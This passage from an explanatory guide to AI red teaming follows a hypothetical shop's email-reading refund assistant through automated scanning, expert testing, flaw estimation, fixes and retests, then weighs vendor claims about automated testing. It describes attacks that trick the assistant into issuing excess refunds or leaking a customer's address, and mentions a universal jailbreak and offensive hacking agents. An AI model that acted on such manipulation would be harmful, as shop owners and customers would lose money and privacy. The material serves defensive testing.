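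Phi-3 was also a set of models with no product around them, unlike three quarters of what the team had tested. The shop's scan has to follow its map. The analyst sets up 40 goals, such as getting another customer's address through a delivery note, and allows 100 tries at each. At the earlier price of $0.05 per try, the 4,000 tries cost $200.

The scan's log has to be complete enough for another person to repeat an attack. PyRIT stores each exchange, including both the original wording of a prompt and the disguised version it sent. Microsoft's hosted scanner removes the hostile inputs from the results of its cloud runs so that developers and non-technical staff don't have to read them. An expert can't build on an attack without seeing it, so before starting, the analyst should check what the tool keeps.

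A scan can also fail silently. If the mail server starts rejecting the scanner's emails as spam after the first 500, the tool may record the other 3,500 tries as passes. The analyst can catch this by mixing in ordinary customer emails and checking that they still get ordinary answers.

### Sorting and confirming the results

The shop's scan raises 600 alarms. If the two experts spent five minutes on each, checking them would take 50 hours, more than six of their ten days, and much of that time would go to false alarms. Checking every alarm is the most obvious way for a combined test to waste its experts' time, and it can happen without anyone choosing it, because the alarms arrive first and look urgent.

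The analyst starts by checking the alarms against the logs. An alarm about a refund is false if the refund tool never paid one, and a refund that broke the rules is a flaw even if the marking program did not flag it. The analyst then groups the remaining alarms by the attack's goal and what the assistant did, which leaves 45 groups. Checking and replaying a few attacks from each group takes about 20 minutes, or 15 hours in all. Twenty of the groups are separate flaws, and the other 25 are duplicates or false alarms.

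A few failed replays are weak evidence that an alarm was false, because an attack that works one time in twenty will fail ten replays in a row about 60% of the time. The analyst shouldn't use failed replays to dismiss an alarm if the log shows that money moved or that a real-looking address left the system. When only the wording of a reply is in question, more replays are easy to run.

Microsoft advises users of its hosted scanner to review results before acting on them, because the scoring models can raise false alarms. An expert can review a sample instead of every result. Wei and colleagues had experts audit a sample from across their program's results to estimate its rate of false alarms, and measured how often a flaw could be triggered again in independent trials. At the shop, an expert spends an hour or two checking ten of the analyst's decisions, five acceptances and five dismissals,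 and checks the rest if several are wrong.

An expert also needs to read a sample of the 3,400 tries that raised no alarm. If the expert reads 100 of them chosen at random and finds no missed success, then by the 3/n rule from the previous section, the true share of misses is below about 3%, with 95% confidence. That could still mean up to about 100 missed successes. The sample can reveal a badly broken marking program, but testers have to use the logs to find other misses.

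### Giving the experts the rest

At Microsoft, an expert supplies the first harmful prompts, PyRIT uses a language model to generate more, and the results point to "hot spots" that the expert then explores. Microsoft also writes that manual probing is often needed to find blind spots, so the expert has to divide their time between the two. Hot spots are where the scan has already had some success, so an expert who spends the whole week on them will follow the scan's categories and neglect whatever those categories leave out.

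*STAR* (2024), a paper on organising human red teaming, warns that people with an open brief tend to drift towards familiar or easily exploited flaws, and that rewards for easily identified harms can make this worse. Telling experts to "look around" may therefore produce a list of findings much like the scan's.

The shop deals with both problems by keeping the scan's results from the experts for three days. The experts still get the map, the list of losses and the list of places that the scanner can't reach. While the analyst sorts alarms, they read the refund rules, write from several customer accounts, send photos of damaged goods and try the delivery notes. They confirm 12 flaws, six of which are also on the scan's list. Of the six new ones, four concern the refund rules, including the trick with the five pans, and two involve photos.

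In MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said it would be useful to distinguish where human testing is most needed. For this shop, the six flaws that only the experts found show where that is. Next time, the shop can connect the scanner to photos and give the automated attacker several customer accounts.

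In the last two days, the experts see the scan's results and look for flaws that combine. The scan has found that the assistant gives out order numbers too readily, which looks minor. The experts have found that it accepts an order number as proof of identity. Together, the two flaws let a stranger obtain a customer's home address, which someone would notice only by reading both sets of findings.

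Each engagement needs a new decision about which work goes to the scanner and which to the expert, because a firm that reuses an old plan may pay an expert for work its own scanner can now do. In the Phi-3 operation, people carried out the gradually escalating conversations by hand, but Microsoft's hosted scanner now offers that technique as a setting. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work, which was a good reason to have people devise new attacks. GPT-Red has since weakened that argument, at least for prompt injection.

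### Estimating how many flaws remain

The scan found 20 flaws and the experts found 12, with 6 in common, so together they found 26 different flaws. The owner can use capture-recapture to get a rough estimate of how many are left. El Emam and Laitenberger (1999) explain in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* that the method began as a way to estimate animal populations, and that software teams have used it to decide whether a document or program needs another inspection.

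The reasoning is short. The scan found 6 of the experts' 12 flaws, or half. If the experts' flaws are a fair sample of all the flaws, the scan found half of those too. Since it found 20, there should be about 40. In general, if one search finds n₁ flaws, another finds n₂, and m are in both lists, the estimate is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 20 × 12 / 6 = 40

That leaves 14 flaws that nobody has found. The formula assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that a flaw the scan found is as likely as any other to be on the experts' list. *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture–recapture model* (2006) treats this as a simplifying assumption. It is doubtful for a scanner and a person, and the resulting estimate can be too high or too low. The table shows three imaginary versions of the assistant that would all give the shop about the same counts.

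| Flaws the assistant really has | Scan finds | Experts find | Expected in common | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, all equally easy to find | 20 | 12 | 6 | 14 |
| 30: 20 in how the model reads text, 10 in the refund rules | 18 + 2 | 5 + 7 | 4.5 + 1.4 | 4 |
| 80: 20 easy, 60 hard | 14 + 6 | 8 + 4 | 5.6 + 0.4 | 54 |

In the version with 30 flaws, the scan and the experts are good at finding different flaws, so their lists overlap little. A small overlap raises the formula's estimate of unseen flaws, so the estimate is too high. The two source-code tools that shared only 10 flaws in OpenMRS are an extreme example. They found 598 and 235 flaws, from which the formula would give a total of about 14,000, while all four techniques together found 1,033. The small overlap more likely means that the tools were looking for different patterns.

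In the version with 80 flaws, both searches find the easy ones but few of the hard ones, so their finds overlap heavily and the estimate is too low. Research on software inspection has mostly run into this error. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the estimates fell substantially short. But those inspectors were people examining the same document, who probably found the same things easy. A scanner and an expert differ much more, so the shop can't assume that 40 is too low.

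No version of the formula accounts for flaws that neither search can reach. Suppose the refund tool miscalculates when a customer has paid in instalments, but the test copy contains no such orders. The counts would still be 20, 12 and 6 whether there were one flaw of this sort or fifty.

How the team runs the test also affects the estimate. If the experts had seen the scan's list and skipped everything on it, the overlap would have been zero and the formula would have given no estimate. If they had spent their time on the scan's hot spots, the overlap would have grown and the estimate would have shrunk. This is another reason to keep the scan results from the experts for the first three days. Flaws they find afterwards go on the list to fix but stay out of the calculation. Both lists also need the same rule for what counts as one flaw. If the analyst had split three of the scan's other flaws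 in two, the scan would have had 23 flaws and the estimate would have been 46.

With an overlap this small, luck matters too. Five flaws in common would have given an estimated total of 48, and seven would have given about 34. The shop can reasonably conclude that more flaws remain and buy a few more expert days, but it shouldn't claim to have found 65% of them.

### Turning one attack into many

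An expert's discovery is a single example, and the programmer needs to know how far the problem extends. MIT Technology Review reports that OpenAI gives GPT-Red attacks that people came up with and asks it to find all the variations. In its announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI says it automated such work because human exercises produce valuable examples but can't supply the volume and variety needed to train a more robust model. The shop isn't training a model, so it needs variety more than volume.

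Getting varied attacks from automated tools was already difficult in 2024. In an experiment OpenAI described that year, its GPT-4T model generated goals for an attacker, such as getting ChatGPT to explain how to steal a car. OpenAI then trained another model to reach each goal, rewarding it both for succeeding and for using attacks that differed from its earlier ones. A model rewarded only for success tends to repeat an attack that works.

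At the shop, the expert who found the trick with the pans specifies that every variant must have the same goal, which is an order whose refunds total more than $100 without staff approval. The number of emails, the time between them, the goods, the reason for the refund and the account that sends the request may change. The program makes 400 variants and checks each one against the payment log.

The trick works with any wording, and when the emails are three weeks apart. It fails when one email asks for all five refunds, which confirms that the tool checks each refund separately. A few variants also get the delivery charge back as a separate refund, which the expert hadn't thought of. The shop counts all of these as one flaw, because one mistake in the tool causes them.

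This step goes wrong when the program varies only the wording. If it wrote 400 polite ways of asking for five refunds on the same afternoon, the programmer might block a fifth request within a day. All 400 variants would then fail, but a customer who spread the requests over several days could still take the $400. For the same reason, the expert keeps 100 of the variants from the programmer until the retest, so that the fix has to stop attacks the programmer hasn't seen.

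### Fixing the flaws

Each fix should go where the cause is. Changing the refund tool so that it adds up all payments on an order, including delivery charges, takes an hour or two and doesn't rely on the model. Adding a line to the assistant's instructions about repeated refund requests would protect the shop only if the model recognized them every time. The address leak needs a change to how the assistant checks identity. Fixing only the other half of the problem, the loose handling of order numbers, would leave the shop exposed to anyone who found an order number on a discarded parcel.

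Some flaws depend on how the model reads a text, and for these the programmer may have to compare several sets of instructions. According to Help Net Security's *PyRIT*, Microsoft uses the tool to test different versions of a product and its instructions to improve protection against prompt injection. The comparison has to include ordinary requests, because new instructions that stop every attack could also anger the shop's customers by refusing a refund to someone with two broken plates. The analyst sends 200 genuine emails from past months to each candidate version and has the customer-service manager read the refusals.

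The owner decides what to fix first and what to leave. For example, the owner may list rude replies that take forty tries to provoke as an accepted risk, with a name and a date. Without that record, the next testing firm will report the same flaw as new and charge for it.

### Rerunning everything

The retest has to use the version that customers will get. In April 2026, AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that would have given anyone who knew it access to the model's hacking abilities. OpenAI says it dealt with the problem, and that its own outside testers confirmed the final configuration blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks of this kind. But AISI couldn't properly test that configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The fix may well work, but the experts who broke the safeguards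 couldn't confirm it. A company commissioning a test can avoid this by including a retest, with access to the final version, in the original contract.

The shop's analyst reruns all 4,000 tries from the scan, the attacks behind the 26 known flaws, and all 400 variants, including the 100 that the programmer hasn't seen. Flaws in ordinary code need only a few tries each. By the 3/n rule, an attack that used to work one time in twenty needs about 60 tries with no successes. Even with 60 tries for each of the 26 flaws, the whole retest takes about 6,000 tries and costs roughly $300. The experts return for half a day to attack the fixes, since a new identity check can have mistakes of its own.

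Suppose 23 of the flaws are gone, but two attacks on the model still succeed occasionally. The new refund total also wrongly includes refunds that staff cancelled, so some honest customers now wait for approval. The programmer corrects the total and the team reruns the tests. The owner then decides whether the two remaining attacks matter enough to delay the release.

After the release, the same tests become regression tests, which check that old flaws haven't come back. The Cloud Security Alliance suggests running tests like these at each release of the product and whenever the model, the instructions or the guardrails change. Somebody has to build this process. Microsoft tells engineers that PyRIT is a research library and needs some code written around it before it can work as part of a release process. It also matters who gets the results, because the shop will release the old flaw again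 if a failed test only adds a line to a log.

Regression tests also become less informative over time, because programmers fix the product against those specific attacks. The shop should return to the map whenever the assistant gains a new tool or permission. For example, if the owner later lets the assistant give store credit as well as refunds, a customer could collect the $400 as credit even if all 26 old flaws stay fixed.

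## Checking a claim that automation can replace human testers

The experts are the most expensive part of the shop's combined test, so the owner will be interested when a seller offers to replace them with automation. Sellers may claim, from weakest to strongest, that automation costs less than human testers, covers more, finds more, or makes them unnecessary. The owner can check the first claim by comparing prices. To prove the last, a seller would have to show that experts given a fair chance find nothing important that the program misses.

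### What sellers of automation claim

SoftwareOne, an online marketplace for business software, lists an automated testing product from the security firm HiddenLayer and says it "eliminates the high cost and time burden of manual red teaming". HiddenLayer makes a much weaker claim on its own site, where it says that automation reduces manual labour for routine testing and that only human teams can provide certain high-value insights.

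Claims about speed are just as imprecise. Mindgard's *Offensive Security Testing for AI Systems* promises to cut testing "from months to minutes", and Palo Alto Networks' *Stop Guessing* promises to find weak points in minutes instead of months. Like Microsoft's account of hours instead of weeks, these figures probably cover only the time spent sending the attacks and marking the replies.

Sellers usually support the claim of wider coverage by counting attacks. Lasso Security, in *Automated AI Red Teaming*, advertises more than 300,000 attack texts, over 500 new variants a week and "100%" of OWASP's lists of risks for language-model applications and agents. Those lists have ten entries each, so one attack per entry is enough to claim 100%. The shop's refund tool could block all 300,000 attacks and still fail in the case of the five pans. OWASP's guide for buyers, *Vendor Evaluation Criteria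 for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0*, treats vague claims of complete coverage as a warning sign, according to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*.

Mindgard also makes the third claim, that its product identifies AI risks "that static code or manual testing cannot detect". Taken literally, this is hard to believe, because a person can send any text that a program can. A person might never try the 400th rewording, which is a fair argument for automation, but Mindgard's page gives no figures to support that either.

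Dreadnode, the firm behind the Crucible study, has published more evidence. The Help Net Security article *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* reports that one person used the firm's agent to run 674 attacks in about three hours on Llama Scout, a model Meta released in April 2025. The attacks pursued 68 harmful goals, and 85% of them succeeded. The model Kimi 2.5 both wrote the attacks and judged the results, and the target was a model with no product around it. A full assessment takes days. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, who co-wrote the study, told the site that nobody had formally compared the agent with experts, and that skilled people still do better on new chains of flaws and on attacks that depend heavily on context.

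The strongest claims come from penetration testing, mostly of ordinary software. In *What Is AI Penetration Testing?*, Shah says that AI tools can replace manual testing and that "AI can handle everything a manual pentester does". Shah works for Aikido, which sells such a tool. Aikido's page also contains a second copy of its questions and answers, formatted for search engines. There, the answer to whether AI tools can replace manual testing is "Not fully", because human testers are still critical for logic flaws. That copy may be left over from an earlier version.

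Aikido bases its "yes" on a comparison using four working web applications. In *Autonomous vs. Manual Pentesting Benchmark*, Shah reports that the AI found critical flaws that manual testers missed under time pressure, including ways to forge electronic signatures and to reach another user's records. Sellers of human testing usually present finding such flaws in an application's logic as their specialty, so the result matters if it holds up.

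The AI could read the applications' source code, though, and the human testers could not. Aikido reasonably argues that real buyers face the same imbalance, because reading a codebase takes a person days and an AI system seconds. But the result still shows the value of having the code. An expert who spent the same week with the code and an AI model to read it might have found those flaws and others. Shah also writes that later improvements closed a "hardening gap", which implies that the human testers had found weak settings that the AI missed.

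Aikido later commissioned the security consultancy Doyensec to compare Aikido's product with a rival, XBOW, and Aikido's product won. Doyensec noted that such platforms broadly claim to match traditional assessments, but its study did not test that claim. Aikido acknowledges that marketing claims in its field have gone beyond the evidence.

In May 2026 Infosecurity Magazine published an opinion piece, *The Beginning of the End of Human Penetration Testing*. The writer had tried many AI tools side by side with human testers and found that the tools worked much faster and with "identical or better accuracy". The piece doesn't give the number of trials, the targets or what each side found, so it is the testimony of one experienced person. The writer also weakens the sellers' case by complaining that commercial tools can cost as much as an entire in-house testing team, struggle with mobile applications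 and sometimes report flaws that don't exist. The writer adds that two human testers of the same application often report completely different findings, which is as good a reason to use several different testers as it is to distrust a single one.

In August 2024, XBOW claimed to match "a top human pentester" and supplied more detail than most companies making such claims. It gave five professionals, from junior to principal, 40 hours to solve 104 tasks that its system also attempted. The tasks were created for the test, each with a flaw to find. XBOW did not conclude that the profession would disappear. FireCompass, which also sells automated testing, answers "Not fully" to the question of whether AI can replace human testers.

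### What sellers of human testing claim

The most quoted figures against the claim come from a Cobalt survey of 455 respondents. Muncaster, under a headline about collapsing trust, reported that the share of organisations "relying entirely" on AI automation fell from 29% to 9% in a year. Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* describes a 20-point drop in full automation "as a preferred approach". The respondents were probably stating a preference, so some who prefer human testers may still run only a scanner because it is all they can afford.

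Whichever wording is right, the survey measured practice or opinion. Nobody gave a tool and a person the same system and counted what each found. Bright Defense, in *Confidence in Automated Pen Testing Drops to 9%* (2026), points out that the figure does not mean that automated tests work 9% of the time or that 91% of professionals reject AI tools. (Bright Defense's own headline, about "confidence", gives much the same impression as the ones about trust.)

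The other answers make the "trust" headline look worse. According to Bright Defense, 47% of respondents preferred a mixture of automation and people, and 44% favoured automation for low-risk systems. Together with the 9%, these add up to exactly 100%, so respondents apparently chose one of three answers, all of which included automation. A more accurate headline would have been that almost everyone surveyed wants some automated testing, but few want only automated testing.

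Cobalt also reports that 78% of security teams had experienced false negatives from automated tools, meaning flaws that the tools missed. Muncaster and Bright Defense describe these as critical flaws. A team that found one miss in five years counts the same as a team that finds one a week. The figure also covers automated tools in general, so it probably counts old rule-based scanners and current AI agents alike. Most importantly, the survey didn't ask whether a human tester had ever missed a critical flaw. If it had, the figure might well have been above 78%.

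The third figure, that 32% of findings in Cobalt's AI tests were high risk, comes from test records. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) analysed more than 16,500 Cobalt tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years, and found that the share across all tests was 12%. This is better evidence than the survey, but a share of findings can be misleading. Suppose one test reports 9 flaws and another reports 25, and 3 in each are high risk. The shares are 33% and 12%, although both clients have the same number of serious flaws. A tester who leaves a chatbot's minor flaws out of the report would raise its share. The figure is a fair reason to test AI products carefully, but it doesn't show whether software or people would find the flaws.

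Cobalt (2026) also polled its own community of testers and reported in a press release that only 1% thought AI-only scanning was effective at finding high-impact flaws, while 58% ranked penetration testing as a service, which Cobalt sells, as the best way to find complex ones. These testers know human testing well, but they also earn money from it, so they have a financial interest in the answers.

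Other sellers of human testing rely on assertion. The German firm usd (2026), reviewing OWASP's guide for buyers, writes that automated tools cannot yet deliver creative, context-aware analysis. That agrees with several of the cases described earlier, but usd gives no figures or examples. Bright Defense reports that Cobalt itself launched an autonomous testing product on 23 July 2026, less than a month after publishing the survey.

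### AI agents and professionals on a live network

The strongest evidence for replacing people comes from ordinary software. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents attack a large university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. All of them started with a student's account. The professionals received $2,000 each and worked for up to ten hours. The researchers' own agent system, ARTEMIS, ran for sixteen hours, but only the first ten counted. It has a supervising model that assigns work to other models, and a separate part that checks findings before submitting them.

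The researchers scored each confirmed flaw for severity and for technical difficulty. A critical flaw earned 8 points for severity, and a merely informational one earned 1. Testers got full marks for difficulty only if they exploited the flaw, and lost some if they merely showed that it existed. The total is

score = Σ (difficulty of the flaw + points for severity)

| Place | Tester | Findings submitted | Share valid | Score |
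|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 3 | Professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| 4 | Professional | 13 | 100% | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS with GPT-5 only | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 11 | OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, a research agent, with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The better ARTEMIS version beat nine of the ten professionals. The scoring method doesn't seem to explain this, because ARTEMIS also ranks second on severity alone. The one professional who beat it had researched the network extensively before the timed test began, so the result may understate the agent's ability.

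Lin and colleagues write in their summary that certain ARTEMIS versions cost $18 an hour, against $60 for a professional. The $18 version came seventh, and the version that came second cost $59 an hour. The $60 is an average salary spread over working hours, and a testing firm would charge far more. The agents' costs, however, leave out the researcher who watched them at all times and could stop them. ARTEMIS was probably still cheaper than hiring a consultant, but a seller who quotes second place and $18 together is combining results from two different versions.

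ARTEMIS worked on several leads at once, while one professional noticed a vulnerable server and never went back to it. ARTEMIS also broke into an old server that none of the professionals managed to attack. Their browsers would not open its page, but ARTEMIS used a command-line tool that ignored the problem. However, ARTEMIS could not work properly with graphical screens. 80% of the professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine, and ARTEMIS missed it. ARTEMIS also reported a successful login when the server had only sent it back to the login page, whereas eight of the ten professionals submitted no invalid findings.

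The professionals together found 49 different flaws, but none found more than 13, so each missed at least 36 that others found in the same ten hours. Along with Cobalt's 78%, this suggests that missing serious flaws is normal for testers of every kind.

Lin and colleagues also gave ARTEMIS hints of decreasing detail about four flaws it had missed, and it found each one with at least one level of hint. They conclude that ARTEMIS could carry out the attacks but had trouble noticing the flaws. That was true of models from 2025, and it agrees with the published findings on AI products, where programs did best once someone had told them where to look.

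The study has limits, which its authors acknowledge. Ten hours is short compared with the usual one or two weeks, and the groups were too small for statistical tests. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked. OpenAI contributed an unrestricted gift. Four of the thirteen authors are affiliated with Gray Swan AI, which sells automated testing and promotes the study in *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*.

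Results published in 2026 point the same way:

- *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) describes an agent that entered a live hacking competition, in which no solutions were available. It broke into 10 of 13 machines and finished in the top 100 of 8,036 active participants. It took all eight easy and medium machines, two of the three hard ones and neither of the two hardest.
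- *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026), from the makers of the open-source tool CAI, puts the cost of 54 hacking challenges at $109 for the tool and $17,218 for people. Its authors add that CAI matched human speed but fell short of human strategic reasoning.
- Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave agents a set of challenges from an earlier experiment in which people, even with AI help, had almost never solved the harder ones. Agents running on models from early 2026 solved every challenge in under an hour with little guidance. The people in the earlier experiment had generally struggled throughout, so this shows how fast agents improved and says little about experts.

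This applies to some parts of an AI product more than others. The shop's mail server and the code that opens attachments are ordinary software, and an agent like ARTEMIS would probably test them as well as most consultants could in a few days. But the university's network had nothing like the assistant, which reads strangers' emails and may follow instructions in them. The testers also didn't need to learn what the university considered a loss, because control of someone else's machine is a serious flaw anywhere. At the shop, they would need to know the refund rule to recognize that issuing five refunds was a flaw.

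The university study fills one gap left by the comparisons on AI systems, because neither side had a list of goals. Both had to look for flaws nobody had named, and ARTEMIS still beat most of the professionals. This is evidence against the claim that only people can search without a script.

For AI systems, sellers can cite automation's lead on Crucible and GPT-Red's 84% against 13%, although neither result comes from hired experts testing a finished product. OpenAI reports the larger advantage and has the most to gain from believing it, but it committed in its announcement to using GPT-Red "alongside human and third-party red-teaming".

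### Who owns the tools

A buyer should also know who profits from the tool. *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (Agent Security Index, 2026) reports ownership as of 9 November 2026. Promptfoo, the tool in NVISO's demonstration, is now part of OpenAI. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips, owns garak, and Microsoft owns PyRIT. The security company Zscaler announced in November 2025 that it was buying SPLX, and the software company Anaconda announced in August 2026 that it was buying Enkrypt AI. CrowdStrike, another security company, has signed an agreement to buy Dreadnode, but the deal has not closed. Mindgard and Gray Swan remain independent.

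These owners have different reasons to want a particular result. OpenAI owns promptfoo and also sells access to models, so a shop whose assistant runs on an OpenAI model could end up testing it with the supplier's own tool. That doesn't mean promptfoo tests OpenAI's models less strictly. Its code is open, so anyone can inspect its attacks, and the shop can run garak or PyRIT on the same version and compare the results. A security company has a reason to report more problems, since each one helps sell the filter that blocks it. Lasso's product, for instance, turns its findings into recommended guardrails.

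PentesterLab (2026), which trains penetration testers, argues that investors fund AI testing start-ups for growth that doesn't require another tester for each new group of customers. A consultancy can keep a person in the loop for as long as the work needs one, but investors see a start-up that does so as having an unfinished product. PentesterLab also expects the last part of a test to be much harder to automate than the first 80%, because it involves more unusual behaviour and missing context. PentesterLab's own customers are human testers, so it has a commercial interest too, but investor pressure would explain why a company might promise to replace testers before it has evidence that it can.

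### A buyer's checklist

The earlier questions about research comparisons reduce to seven for a seller's claim, whichever side it comes from.

1. Targets: what did they attack, how many systems were there, and was any of them an AI product with data and tools?
2. Human baseline: who were the people, and did they have the same documents and code as the program?
3. Budget: how many hours, tries and dollars did each side have, counting the people who set up and watched the tool?
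4. Unit of counting: is the figure a number of flaws, alerts, successful attacks or opinions?
5. Confirmation: who checked the findings, and did they know which side each one came from?
6. Exclusions: which kinds of flaw, target or failed run are missing from the total?
7. Goals: who decided what the attackers should look for?

The table applies them to Aikido's claim that AI can do everything a manual tester does, and to Cobalt's figure that 78% of teams had seen automated tools miss flaws.

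| Question | Aikido: AI does everything | Cobalt: 78% saw misses |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Four web applications, with no sign that any was an AI product | Whatever systems the respondents had |
| Human baseline | Manual testers without the source code; Aikido's summary gives no number or experience | None |
| Budget | Hours for the AI and weeks for the manual tests, with no prices in the summary | Unknown, and different for every respondent |
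| Unit of counting | Flaws, described by kind | People who recall at least one miss |
| Confirmation | Aikido built the report, and its summary names no outside checker | The respondents' word |
| Exclusions | Weak settings, where the manual testers did better at first | Misses that nobody noticed, and all misses by people |
| Goals | The manual tests concentrated on settings and compliance, so the two sides may have had different aims | Nobody set a goal, because nobody ran a test |

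Aikido's evidence supports a narrower claim, that an AI agent with the source code can find serious logic flaws that hurried testers without the code miss. Cobalt's figure supports the claim that most security teams know of a flaw that some automated tool missed, but it doesn't show that a person would have caught it. Neither company tested protection for an assistant that reads email and pays refunds, which is what the shop wants to buy.

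The owner can get better evidence from a trial, which most respondents in Aikido's own survey wanted before relying on AI testing. Someone who works for neither side plants ten flaws in a copy of the assistant, including a refund tool that checks each refund separately and a lookup account that can read every order. The seller's tool and a hired expert get the same documents, code and deadline, and the owner records the full cost of each, including setup hours. The customer-service manager then judges the reports with the names removed, also counting any real flaws that nobody planted.

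Ten planted flaws are too few to rank the scanner against the expert. If the scanner finds eight, its true rate for flaws of this sort could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%, and the test includes only flaws that whoever planted them thought of. But one serious flaw that the expert finds and the scanner misses is enough to disprove a claim that the scanner finds everything. If the scanner misses only flaws that a programmer could check for at each release, the owner has a good reason to hire the expert less often. If it misses the flaw in the refund tool, the owner should ask the seller what information the scanner would have needed and who would have had to supply it.
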